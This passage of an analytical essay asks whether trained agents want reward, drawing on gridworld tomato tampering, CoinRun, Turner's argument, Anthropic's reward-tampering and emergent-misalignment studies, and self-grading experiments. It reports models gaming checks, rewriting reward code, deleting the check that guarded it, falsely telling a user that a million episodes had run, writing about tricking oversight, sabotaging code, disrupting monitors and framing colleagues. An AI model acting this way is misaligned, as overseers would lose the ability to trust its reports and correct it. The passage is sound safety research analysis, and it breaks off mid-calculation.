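On the dispositional account, there is a good case that the TI-considering agent wants whatever its present reward function rewards. In the three-step example, it takes the actions it believes will get diamonds delivered. It would keep delivering them even if someone guaranteed that the reward signal would stay at 10, because its calculation ignores the signal it will actually receive. It therefore passes both tests that separated a cleaning robot that wants the number from one that wants a clean floor.

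But the function may not reward what the designer intended. If it mistakenly rewards rocks, the same agent pursues rocks just as hard. A cleaning robot of this design whose function scored photographs would refuse to rewrite the function, because its successor might stop producing clean-looking photographs. It would still hang a picture of a clean floor in front of the camera. If we tested only whether it would rewrite the function, we would wrongly conclude that it wanted clean floors. Basing reward on the agent's beliefs brings its goal closer to an actual clean floor, but the goal still depends on how its model represents cleanliness and how its function reads that model. Either could differ from what the office manager means by a clean floor.

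The TI-ignoring agent is harder to describe. Someone who wants a mango, and knows that a pill will make her forget about mangoes, will get the mango before she takes the pill. The TI-ignoring agent might take the pill first, even if it knows what the pill does. Everitt, Filan and colleagues point out that an agent could have a model of the world that includes self-modification and still plan as if its present policy would continue. Such an agent fails to act on some of its beliefs, which weakens the case that it wants diamonds on the dispositional account. On Schroeder's account, whether it wants diamonds would depend on how it learns, which the formula doesn't specify. A planner that never learns from reward could use the same formula, and so could the program in the gridworld experiment that learned values for rocks and diamonds.

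In all these designs, the agent avoids tampering with its reward function because of how the designer wrote its objective, so its behavior isn't evidence about what ordinary training produces. A trained system that leaves its reward function alone may have learned to judge the future by its present aims, but it may also be acting from habit or have failed to notice that it could tamper.

An experimenter could test whether a system judges the future by its present reward function by offering it two changes to that function. One would reward the system whatever it did, and the other would be a genuine correction requested by a person. A system that judges by its present reward function and foresees how a change would affect its later behaviour should resist both. A system that had only learned to leave its reward function alone unless a person asked would refuse the first and accept the second.

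## Small trained game players that tamper or miss the goal

Ordinary training adjusts a neural network until its actions bring more reward. It doesn't write an objective into the network, so researchers have to work out afterward what the network pursues, if anything. Two game players, tiny compared with today's models, became standard examples of how this can go wrong. One learned to falsify its own observations, and the other learned to run past the coin that would have earned it a reward.

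### The tomato world

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of test worlds, each on a board of at most ten by ten tiles. In one of them, the agent waters tomatoes by walking over their tiles, and each watered tomato has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The agent earns reward at each step for every tomato that looks watered. If it steps on a tile that holds a bucket, it puts the bucket over its head and every tomato looks watered to it, although the plants haven't changed.

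The reward function depends on what the agent sees, so using the bucket is input tampering, like hanging a photograph in front of the cleaning robot's camera. Leike and colleagues also kept a performance score based on how many tomatoes were really watered, which the agent never received. Over a 100-step episode, an agent gets the most reward by going to the bucket and staying there, but the best performance score by walking around the plants.

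They trained agents with two algorithms, A2C and Rainbow (an extension of DQN), for a million steps each. They repeated the training from 20 random starting points and dropped the worst quarter of the runs, because the results varied a lot. With both algorithms, the agents learned to collect a high reward but scored poorly on performance.

Leike and colleagues write that the agents "happily modify their observations", but also ask how an agent could know better. As far as the agent can tell, the bucket might be a switch for a sprinkler that waters every plant at once. The agent had no way to know that it was tampering, so this wasn't a test of informed tampering.

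### How reward changes a policy

A2C is a policy-gradient method. Its policy is a network that takes the board as a grid of numbers and gives a probability to each of the four moves. We write this as π_θ(a | s), where s is the agent's input, a is a move, and θ is all the adjustable numbers in the network.

The agent first plays for a few steps, choosing moves at random according to these probabilities. The training program then adds up the reward that followed each move, discounting later rewards, to get the return G_t. Next, it works out how to change θ to make that move slightly more likely in that situation. Finally, it makes the change in proportion to the return:

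θ ← θ + α · G_t · ∇_θ log π_θ(A_t | S_t)

The last factor is the direction in which to change θ, and α is a number that keeps the steps small.

For example, suppose a policy consists of two scores, one for going to the bucket and one for going to the tomatoes, and the higher score gets the higher probability. Both start at 0, so each choice has a probability of 50%. The bucket brings a return of 10, the tomatoes bring 4, and α is 0.1. If the agent tries the bucket, the update adds 0.5 to the bucket's score and subtracts 0.5 from the other, which raises the bucket's probability to 73%. If the agent tries the tomatoes, their probability rises to only 60%. Trying either option makes it more likely, but the bucket gains more, so over many episodes the policy comes to choose it almost every time.

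In practice, A2C also trains a critic, like the one in Tan's pole-balancing program, and updates the policy with the critic's prediction error instead of the full return. If the critic predicts a return of 7, the bucket's return of 10 counts as +3 and the tomatoes' return of 4 counts as −3, so trying the tomatoes makes the agent less likely to try them again.

The training update uses the return, but the policy network's only input is the board. An agent can therefore learn to tamper without representing reward at all. It moves onto the bucket by chance, the update makes the moves that led there more likely, and after enough repetitions the agent goes there directly.

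Rainbow is a less clear case. It picks the move with the highest estimated return, so its estimates represent reward in a thin sense. But it has no model of what produces the reward, so it can't represent the reward at the bucket as false.

The A2C agent might still want something. It could be disposed to do whatever makes the tomatoes look watered, or it could have a habit of walking to one tile. An experimenter could tell which by moving the bucket after training. An agent that wanted watered-looking tomatoes should follow the bucket if it can recognise it, while one with a habit should walk to the old tile. To test whether the agent wants the signal, the experimenter could add a tile that raised the reward without changing the view. But an agent that wanted the signal would need some way to find out what the new tile did, and the A2C policy has none once training stops.

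### The moved coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without hitting an obstacle. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels of this game for 200 million steps using PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how far one update can change the policy. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent could still get past obstacles and enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

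An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it fairly often, because the coin may lie in its path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A program that chose at random between three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%. They think the agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid dying or getting stuck, and they show it jumping against the wall at the end of a level with the coin in view behind it. Langosco and colleagues' baseline was instead how often the agent would have hit an invisible coin. Their agent missed the real coin less often than this baseline predicted, so the coin may have attracted it weakly.

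The problem was easy to fix. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes another remedy. Spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level during training led the agent to find coins anywhere in a level.

### What the coin player might want

The coin player didn't tamper with anything, and touching the coin still earned a reward of 10. An agent that runs past the coin gives up both the reward signal and what it measures, so it is hard to see the agent as wanting either.

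A disposition to move right explains what the agent did without assuming that it wanted reward and wrongly believed the reward was at the end of the level. The policy processes one picture at a time, has no memory of earlier pictures and never receives the reward as an input, so it could not have detected that reaching the end brought nothing. Training might still, in principle, have built such a belief into the network.

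Langosco and colleagues also checked whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had always been in training. When they made the wall passable, the agent went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. The critic, however, predicted the highest return when the agent was touching the wall. In a comparison of 950 images, the critic's predictions barely changed when a coin was in view.

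What the agent wants therefore depends on the account of desire. On the dispositional account, it wants at most to go right. Pober's theory, which identifies desires with predictions of reward, suggests that it wants to be at the wall. On Arpaly and Schroeder's original theory, it could even want the coin, if the game's reward code counts as part of the agent. It would be odd to say this of an agent that keeps running past coins, which is a reason not to count the reward code as part of the agent. The agent does not want the signal on any of these accounts.

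It may also want nothing and only have a habit of moving right. To distinguish goals from habits, Langosco and colleagues propose comparing how probable a path would be if an agent were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if a simple device were following a fixed rule for each kind of tile it sees. In a 20-by-20 gridworld, their method gave a path straight to the goal's former location a probability above 99.9% of being goal-directed. A path that wandered at random until it met a familiar route got about 7%. But they generated these paths artificially instead of taking them from a trained network, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large, complex environments.

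In another of their games, the agent earned reward by opening chests, each of which used up a key. During training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When they reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which were displayed in a corner of the screen. The agent pursued keys as if they were valuable in themselves, although their only use had been to open chests.

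### Turner's argument

Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that policy-gradient training generally won't produce agents that care mainly about reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. An update strengthens the computations in the network that led to the rewarded action. If a robot gets a reward each time it puts trash in a bin, those computations are probably about trash and bins, and strengthening them doesn't automatically create thoughts about reward.

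If the robot later learns that a button triggers the reward, it can foresee that pressing the button would make it press more in future and put away less trash. Its decisions still come from computations that steer it toward putting trash away, so it has a reason not to press. The TI-considering agent is designed to reason this way, but Turner expects ordinary training to produce such reasoning in a sufficiently intelligent agent.

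One objection is that training selects for policies that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. In CoinRun, training selected for reaching the end of the level as much as for reaching the coin. Turner also makes the comparison with evolution that Cohen disputes.

The tomato agent doesn't refute Turner's argument, because it had access to its bucket from the start. Turner accepts that an agent that hits the reward button while exploring early in training will become more likely to hit it again, so he recommends keeping the button away from the agent until it can predict what pressing it would do.

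The tomato agent's behavior is not enough to show that it is a reward optimizer, even by Turner's definition, which doesn't require an agent to represent reward. The agent reliably takes the reward and leaves the tomatoes dry, but we have seen it do so in only one situation, where going for the reward and going for the bucket are the same thing. It would have to make similar choices in many other situations before we could say that it was pursuing reward.

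### Replies to Turner

Turner later specified that the essay was about policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the world, such as PPO. He accepts that AIXI would tamper, but doubts that real training produces anything like it.

Other critics think the argument fails even for trained policies. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that once a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to bring reward will tend to work better than trying to do the task, so training should come to favour reward-seeking. The two strategies do equally well only if the reward matches the task perfectly in practice, which Christiano considers an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden gave the example of an AI that learns from human ratings, which can almost always do slightly better by working out which action will get the highest rating.

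Byrnes answered that a small advantage in reward may not be decisive, because other features of the training method may favour a different policy. An agent that already values the task and understands its own situation might also avoid experiences that would change its values. Richard Ngo, another commenter, added that even an agent that doesn't deliberately avoid such experiences may settle on goals other than reward if it hasn't explored everything.

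A simplified calculation shows what this disagreement depends on. Suppose a policy has probability p of using a reward-seeking strategy and otherwise just does the task, and reward-seeking earns Δ more on average. If the policy consists of two scores, as in the bucket example, the average push toward reward-seeking is proportional to

p(1 − p) · Δ

Even a small Δ pushes the policy toward reward-seeking, but the push is about 250 times weaker when p is 0.001 than when p is 0.5, and it is zero when p is 0. Enough training will therefore make a policy act on beliefs about reward more often if it already does so occasionally, but not if it never does. This is only a rough picture, because real networks don't choose between two finished strategies, and training can gradually build new ones.

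CoinRun provides some evidence for each side. When running right always earned the reward, the agent learned to run right, as Turner would expect. But putting the coin elsewhere in 2% of levels changed what it learned, so an occasional mismatch between reward and task might also be enough to teach a policy to pursue reward. However, the CoinRun agent could see the coin, whereas a policy can pursue reward only if it can use what it sees and knows to predict what will be rewarded.

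Language models are better placed to do this. In a follow-up, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner withdrew one of his original arguments, that reward-seeking is unlikely to become an agent's main goal because agents don't know about reward early in training. A language model learns the concept of reward from text before its reinforcement learning begins, so p may be above zero from the start. Turner now thinks direct reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously.

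Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives another reason to expect reward-seeking. Reward is a simple goal that applies to every task in training, so training on many tasks may strengthen reward-seeking more often than any goal specific to one task. The same reasoning applies to some other goals, such as getting deployed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on the question. It found that an OpenAI model became more responsive during training to what it believed its grader rewarded.

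### Language models in the gridworlds

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the gridworlds to text and tested four language models from 2025 on them, without training the models on the task. Each model saw the board as rows of symbols, along with its last four observations and moves. The prompt told the model which symbol represented it and which moves it could make. It didn't explain the other symbols, set a goal or show the reward. These are the average scores in the tomato world, where episodes lasted 50 steps:

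| Model | Reward, from tomatoes that looked watered | Hidden score, from tomatoes that were watered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

The last model watered the tomatoes best, and its two scores were identical, so it apparently never benefited from the bucket. Çağatan and Zhao estimate that the highest possible scores are about 55 for reward and 15 for watering. But they inferred these figures from the 2017 study, whose episodes were twice as long, so the models may have come closer to the true maximums than to these estimates.

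Çağatan and Zhao describe the gaps between the two scores as specification gaming that emerges without training. But nothing in the models' input indicated that there was a reward. A model could have received the same scores by stepping onto an unexplained symbol while exploring, seeing a board full of watered tomatoes, and staying there.

In another of the worlds, such a gap can arise easily. The agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut to the goal if a supervisor is present, which happens half the time. The hidden score always subtracts the 30 points. A model that had learned nothing about supervisors and always took the shortcut would have an average gap of 15 points. All four models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was present, and GPT-5-mini had a gap of 14.7.

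A good hidden score can be equally misleading. One world has a tile that may shut the agent down and a button that disables the shutdown, and the hidden score is higher for agents that don't press the button. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27, close to the maximum. Its written reasoning shows that it mistook the shutdown tile for an item to collect, so it wasn't deliberately accepting the risk of shutdown.

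Some of the failures came from not knowing the task. In a simplified version of the boat race from *Coast Runners*, Qwen3-235B-Instruct's hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96 when Çağatan and Zhao told it to complete laps. They point out that Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48.42 without that instruction, so a capable model can infer the task from the board. That result doesn't show that the weaker models understood the task and chose to cheat.

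They also trained smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the worlds, but not the tomato world. In the boat race, the models learned to step back and forth on a single tile. The two largest started with a low reward and a low hidden score, and ended with a reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to a lack of exploration, because the models found the trick immediately and never tried a full lap. But Leike and colleagues had designed the race so that stepping back and forth earns as much as sailing around the track, so even a model that tried a lap would have had no extra reward to learn from.

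These results fit the policy-gradient account, in which training strengthens whatever behavior earns reward first, and they don't require the models to represent reward. An experimenter would have to explain the tomatoes, the bucket and the score to the model for an informed test.

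## Language models that rewrote their own reward code

In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran a tampering test on a language model that had much more information about its situation. They told the model that it was in training and where to find the training code, and they let it edit files. *Sycophancy to subterfuge* describes the result as the first known case of a model going from mild ways of gaming its reward to tampering with it, without any training on tampering. The model tampered very rarely, and researchers disagree about what those cases show.

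### Four tasks that rewarded cheating

Denison and colleagues trained the model on a series of tasks in which cheating earned reward, then tested it on a final task it had never seen. In *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024), McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues reused the tasks with small changes and published the prompts.

| Task | What the user asks for | What earns a high reward |
|---|---|---|
| Political views | An answer to a political question, after describing their own views | Agreeing with the user |
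| Poetry | A rating for some bad poems they want to submit to graduate schools | A generous rating |
| Checklist (two versions) | Confirmation that every check was done before an expensive training run, though the model's own share was not | Recording that the checks are complete |
| Reward code (test only) | The number of training episodes so far | Rewriting the reward function |

According to the instructions, a preference model computed the reward by scoring how helpful, honest and harmless the answers were. The instructions also gave the model being tested simple commands for reading and writing files, and a place to reason that neither the user nor the preference model could see.

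The training method was expert iteration, in which the model attempts a task many times and the training program trains it to produce more attempts like those that earned enough reward. In one version of the experiment, only successful cheating earned reward. Another version added the preference model's score.

In the final task, the model had access to a folder with two files. One contained a reward function that returned −10 whatever the model did. The other, whose name indicated that it blocked reward hacking, checked that the function still returned −10. The user asked for the number of episodes, which neither file contained, so the model could not answer.

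### How often the model tampered

The trained model rewrote the reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730. In seven of those trials, it also got past the check. A comparison model trained to be helpful but not on the earlier tasks never tampered in 100,000 trials, so its true rate is very probably below 3 in 100,000, which is about a forty-fifth of the trained model's rate. Training on the earlier tasks clearly made tampering more likely, though it stayed rare.

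Cheating spread much more easily between the earlier tasks. In the AXRP podcast episode *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, the host recalls that training on the earlier tasks raised the rate of checklist editing from zero to somewhere above 40%. Hubinger, one of Denison's co-authors, thought that was about right.

Denison and colleagues also tried to remove the tampering. Adding the preference model's score to the training made no significant difference. They then retrained a model that had completed all the training, this time teaching it not to flatter users. This reduced tampering substantially, by roughly half according to the interview, but the model still tampered significantly more than the comparison model.

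The drop suggests that flattery and tampering had something in common, such as a general readiness to cheat. If the model had simply wanted reward, learning that flattery no longer earned reward should have stopped it from flattering without making it less willing to edit the reward function. But the retraining could also have weakened a desire for reward, so the drop is only mild evidence against such a desire.

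### What the transcripts contain

Denison and colleagues counted any trial in which the model raised the number returned by the function as reward tampering, whatever reason it gave. Critics who read the transcripts found many of them harmless or confused. Often the model wrote that a function that always returned −10 was useless for training, said that it would fix the problem, and told the user what it had changed.

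In one of the seven trials that got past the check, the model wrote a new function that returned −10 for the phrase used in the check and was meant to call a real preference model for everything else. It then explained the repair to the user, including how it had kept the check from failing. Denison and colleagues later added a note to their paper saying that several of the seven trials involved honest attempts at the task and edits made out of confusion.

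Other transcripts are harder to excuse. In one, the model wrote in its reasoning that it wanted to maximise its reward and should find a way past the check. It edited the function to return 15, but the check caught the change. In another, it deleted the check, set the reward to a million, and told the user that a million training episodes had taken place.

One critic classified 25 of the transcripts. He thought 14 showed a bad motive, and that in six the motive was clearly bad and the model had not told the user about the edit. At these rates, the full 45 cases would include about 25 with a bad motive and about 11 with a clearly bad motive and an undisclosed edit. Both figures are well above what we would expect from the comparison model's record, so the criticism weakens the claim about motives more than the claim that the training had an effect.

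Hubinger accepts that the model was explicitly scheming to get reward in only about half of the cases that got past the check, and that it made up justifications in others. But he doesn't consider those others harmless, because the user had only asked for a number and the model took extra steps to edit the reward function.

He also suggests that the preference model may have taught the model to sound helpful and honest, and that this way of writing spread to its private reasoning. The kind explanations would then be as unreliable as the scheming ones. However, the model also gave users such explanations in the version of the experiment without the preference model's score, so the preference model can't fully account for them.

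### Whether the task was a fair test

A good tampering test requires the model to know that it can change its reward. Denison's model had reasons to doubt this. According to its instructions, a preference model computed its reward, but the function in the folder didn't use one. In McKee-Reid and colleagues' version of the instructions, scores range from roughly −5 to 15, so the function's constant −10 falls outside the range. A model that believed its instructions could reasonably conclude that the file was broken or that someone was testing the model.

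When AXRP's host asked why the researchers gave the model a question it couldn't answer, Hubinger replied that this would push it to explore the folder. The models were from the Claude 2 generation and were not good at working with files, so the researchers kept everything simple. They also chose not to adjust the task after seeing results, because they might have kept adjusting it until the model tampered. That is a good reason to trust the count, but the task is still confusing.

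The confusion also makes the 32,723 trials without tampering harder to interpret. The model may have had no interest in reward, but it may also have failed to find the file, thought that the file did nothing, or taken the second file as a sign that someone would catch it tampering.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies, including this one. Three reviewers independently judged whether it measured what it claimed to, how fully it covered reward hacking, and whether its results would generalise. All three advised caution on every point. They rated the study as making reward hacking "weakly plausible", a label that describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. One of their main concerns was that the training was artificial and might have no counterpart in ordinary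 development. Researchers have since studied cheating that arises in real training, but in neither kind of study can they identify a motive just by counting how often a model cheats.

### Habit, imitation or desire

A few transcripts fit well with the idea that the model wanted the reward signal. In them, it identifies the function as the source of its reward, says that it wants more, and changes the number. Unlike the tomato-watering agent, it can represent reward and reason about how to get it. But if it mainly wanted the reward signal, it is odd that it tampered only once in every 730 trials. Limited ability and fear of the check could explain part of this. A weak or occasional desire for the signal would also fit.

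One transcript resembles the case in which the cleaning robot learns that its number will always stay at 1. The model set its reward to 15, reasoned that every action would now earn 15, and filled its answer with nonsense syllables. Up to that point, it behaved as if it had been working only for the signal. It then wrote that it had had enough fun and went back to looking for the number of episodes, although the file still returned 15. A model that wanted only the signal would have had no reason to resume the search.

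The harmless-looking repairs fit better with a desire for the referent, which here is a helpful and honest answer. A model that wanted to give such answers might want to fix a reward function that couldn't recognise them, much as a robot that wanted clean floors might fix its own camera. But the model often replaced the constant −10 with a constant 10 or 15, which doesn't measure helpfulness any better. Either it didn't understand what a working reward function needed to do, or its talk of repairs was an excuse.

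Habit explains the pattern of results across the tasks more easily. The checklist training had rewarded the model for changing a file to make unfinished work look finished. In the final task, the model again had an editable file and a request it couldn't honestly complete. A habit formed on checklists should carry over strongly to other checklists and weakly to reward code, which is what happened. The habit would have to be flexible, though, because rewriting a function requires the model to understand the code and choose a new value.

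The model may also have been acting out a familiar kind of story. Language models learn from text that includes stories and essays about machines that cheat. A file with a name indicating that it blocks reward hacking could prompt a model to continue such a story, and the episode with the nonsense syllables reads like a comic version of one.

AXRP's host raised a similar possibility, that writing about AI safety might teach models to misbehave. Hubinger was sceptical, and described earlier work at Anthropic to find the training texts with the most influence on models that said they didn't want to be shut down. Many of the top results had nothing to do with AI, and one was about a man dying of thirst in the desert. That study concerned shutdown, so it is weak evidence about where reward tampering comes from. It also doesn't rule out imitation, since a model can copy a human character as easily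 as a fictional machine.

The comparison model gives better evidence because it never tampered, although it was presumably trained on much the same stories and was given the same suggestive file name. The stories alone were therefore not enough to cause tampering. The earlier tasks may still have made the trained model more likely to imitate a cheating AI, in which case imitation and training would both have contributed.

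Changing details of the setup could help distinguish these explanations. If the reward file had a dull name and nothing mentioned hacking, a model that was imitating stories should tamper less, while a model that wanted reward should tamper just as often, provided it still understood what the file did. Researchers could test for habit by making the edit lower the reward and telling the model so, since a model acting from habit might still make the edit.

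Even a tampering rate of one in 730 could matter if training continued, because training can strengthen a strategy that a model already uses occasionally. The same point comes up in the debate about Turner's essay. If training had included the final task, each successful edit would have made the next more likely.

### Repeated attempts without retraining

Models can also learn to cheat without any change to their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. McKee-Reid and colleagues let a model attempt a task and showed it the reward. If the reward was too low, they asked the model to reflect on how to do better and let it try again, and it could still see its earlier attempts and reflections. They used four OpenAI models that had been trained to be helpful, harmless and honest, and gave them no training on the earlier tasks.

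On the harder version of the checklist, GPT-4o-mini never cheated in 10,240 single attempts, but it cheated in 2% of sequences when it could reflect and retry. Extra attempts alone can't explain this. Given no cases in 10,240 attempts, its true rate was very probably so low that it would cheat in well under 1% of sequences of ten independent attempts. The other three models rarely or never cheated in single attempts, but with reflection and retries their rates rose to as much as 97%. More capable models generally needed fewer reflections to start cheating.

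These models responded to the reward they had just seen, and some changed from an honest report to a false one, so they were not simply repeating a habit from training on the checklist. But the instructions included a question about how they could improve a low score, which gave them a reason to pursue reward. A model that wanted only to follow instructions could have behaved the same way, because it would have wanted a higher score as a means of following them.

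The tasks also gave every honest report a low reward, because the checklist was incomplete and the prompt said it was too late to finish it. After several failures, the models had little left to try besides a false report. It would help to know what the models would do if an honest report could also earn a high reward, or if the request to reflect asked for accuracy instead of a better score.

None of this led to reward tampering. McKee-Reid and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini repeated attempts at the reward-code task, and neither model raised the reward. The researchers didn't report trying the task on the two more capable models, which had cheated most readily on the checklist. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were strongly encouraged to improve their scores, so their failure may be better evidence of how hard the task was than of what they wanted.

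Tampering appeared only after McKee-Reid and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on the earlier tasks. They collected training examples from either single attempts or sequences with reflection, and ran the whole procedure three times with each method. When they tested the trained models on single attempts, those trained on reflective sequences tampered in two of the three runs, though very rarely, while those trained on single attempts never did.

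The comparison is not clear-cut because only one single-attempt model and two reflective ones completed all the training. Two of the three single-attempt runs and one of the reflective runs ended early because the model produced too few successful examples of cheating to train on. Reflection may have mattered mainly because it produced more examples of cheating on the harder tasks.

In one case of tampering, the model wrote in its private reasoning that changing the function would "trick the oversight into giving me a higher score". This is more explicit than most transcripts from Denison's experiment, and it is better explained by a desire for reward than by confusion. But the model had just trained on attempts selected for successful cheating. If those attempts contained similar reasoning, the model may have learned to write such sentences along with the cheating.

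### Models that graded themselves

Both of these experiments relied partly on what models wrote about their reasons. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, instead compared what happened when a model's grade for its own work did and didn't determine its reward. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in a sentence. These are the approximate gaps between the models' average grades for themselves and their actual accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1:

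| Condition | What sets the reward | Gap on summaries | Gap on film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | an external score | no self-grade | no self-grade |
| Grade ignored | an external score | 0.55 | near zero or negative |
| Grade counts | the model's own grade | 0.92 | 0.20 |

When the grade counted, Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Mistral also inflated its grades but still got about 75% of the arithmetic right, so a model can inflate its grades without abandoning the task.

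More than half of the gap on summaries appeared even when the grade didn't affect reward. Africa and Ting call this overconfidence. Part of it may come from the external score, ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary in different words can score badly, so a model may give it a high grade without exaggerating. The remaining difference of about 0.37 is better evidence of the effect of control over the reward.

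Africa and Ting also prove that inflating the grade is the best policy when it is always possible. Suppose the highest reward is 1 and honest work earns at most r. At any step, the value of claiming full marks exceeds the value of honest work by at least

1 − r

For instance, if honest work earns at most 0.8, the advantage is at least 0.2, however much the agent discounts the future. Like Ring and Orseau's argument about the delusion box, this applies to an ideal reward maximiser, and the trained models may or may not have been maximisers of that kind.

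The training method can explain the inflated grades even if the model has no desire for reward. Africa and Ting used REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method that compares each reward with a running average. Suppose the average is 0.75. If the model gives a summary a grade of 1, the difference is +0.25, and the update makes both the summary and its grade more likely. If the model gives a summary a grade of 0.5, the difference is −0.25, and the update makes both less likely. The quality of the summaries affects the updates only if it affects the grades. Over 500 rounds, the model can learn to write high grades, with little pressure left to write good summaries.

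The model received the same prompt whether or not its grade counted, so at the start it could not tell which condition it was in. Its first high grades were therefore equally good or bad evidence of what it wanted in both conditions, and the difference between the conditions came from the updates that followed. The result favours the explanation that the models learned a habit, as the tomato agent learned to go to the bucket. The models might also have come to want high grades, or even reward, but the result can be explained without assuming that they did.

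Researchers could test this by telling the trained model that its grades no longer affect its reward, or that low grades now earn more. A model with a habit of writing 1 should keep writing 1, while one that wanted reward should change its grades if it believed what it was told. Researchers later used the same idea to study OpenAI's o3, by changing what it believed about its grader. Africa and Ting point out that cutting the link between grades and reward might not be enough for more capable models, which could inflate their grades to influence whether people deploy them. Such a model would want high grades as a means to deployment, and might not want reward at all.

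## Cheating by language models in real training runs

Denison and colleagues had to build tasks that rewarded cheating. Developers also find unplanned cheating in the coding tasks they use to train commercial models. In these tasks, the model writes a program, automated tests run it, and the model earns reward if the tests pass. Some models make the tests pass without solving the problem. Interfering with the tests is reward tampering, though most researchers use the wider term reward hacking.

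### Misbehaviour that spread from coding tasks

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in November 2025, is the best-known study of cheating by language models in real training runs. They used reinforcement learning to train a model on coding tasks from Anthropic's own production training that were open to cheating. According to Golechha, Black and Bloom in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, the researchers either described the cheats in the prompt or first trained the model on invented news articles, research papers and blog posts that described them.

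At about the point in training when the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in situations that had nothing to do with passing tests. It cooperated with people who had malicious aims and tried to sabotage code. The researchers measured the change with six evaluations, including one that gave the model a chance to disrupt a monitoring system and another that let it frame a colleague.

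A desire for the reward signal doesn't explain this well. Framing a colleague had never earned the model any reward, and the model had no obvious reason to expect it would. A general readiness to break rules is a better explanation, and it would also explain how cheating spread between tasks in Denison's experiment. The coding tasks were real, but the researchers gave the model knowledge of the cheats, so the study doesn't show how often a model would have found them on its own.

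Anthropic's training tasks and Claude's weights are not public. Golechha and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, therefore repeated the experiment with four open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families. They chose programming problems so hard that a leading model solved only about 5% of them, which left cheating as the easiest way to pass. When the prompt described the cheats and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat in most versions of the training. When the models knew of the cheats only from documents, both Olmo models learned to use them and neither GPT-OSS model did. These are the rates of misbehaviour for the Olmo models that had learned from documents, with two training runs each:

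| Model | Average over six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

Framing a colleague accounts for more than half of the average misbehaviour in three of the four runs. A general turn towards misbehaviour should have been spread more evenly across behaviours. The larger Olmo model misbehaved significantly more than a copy that had the same training with the cheats disabled. The comparison is less clear for the smaller model, because its copy also began to misbehave more. In two of the four models, training on the documents alone raised the average before any reinforcement learning, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not found. Some of the effect may therefore come from reading about cheating rather than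 from being rewarded for it.

Golechha and colleagues also varied a penalty for moving away from the model's original behaviour. With a high penalty, the larger Olmo model more often cheated while writing reasoning that looked like a real attempt at the problem. Without the penalty, it reasoned openly about the cheat and misbehaved more elsewhere. They suggest that a cheat the model doesn't mention may be closer to a memorised routine, which would not affect the rest of its behaviour. The smaller Olmo model's results don't fit this explanation very well. When the prompt included the cheats, its average rate of misbehaviour elsewhere was 4.0% without the penalty and 4.3% with a high one.

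### Permission to cheat

MacDiarmid and colleagues limited the spread from cheating to wider misbehaviour by telling the model in the training prompt that hacking was allowed, a method known as inoculation prompting. The model still learned to cheat and earned reward for it, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared.

Policy-gradient training may explain this. An update makes a rewarded action more likely given the input, which includes the prompt. If the prompt forbids cheating or doesn't mention it, the update can strengthen only whatever made the model cheat anyway. If the prompt allows cheating, the update can partly strengthen the model's tendency to do what the prompt allows.

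A toy calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the probability that a model cheats is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(c + m))

where c is a general readiness to cheat and m counts only when the prompt gives permission. At the start c is −4.6, so the model cheats 1% of the time without permission. It is also good at following instructions, so m is 4.6, and with permission it cheats half the time. Training then rewards cheating until the model does it 95% of the time, which requires a total of about 2.9. When both numbers are active, each update raises them equally.

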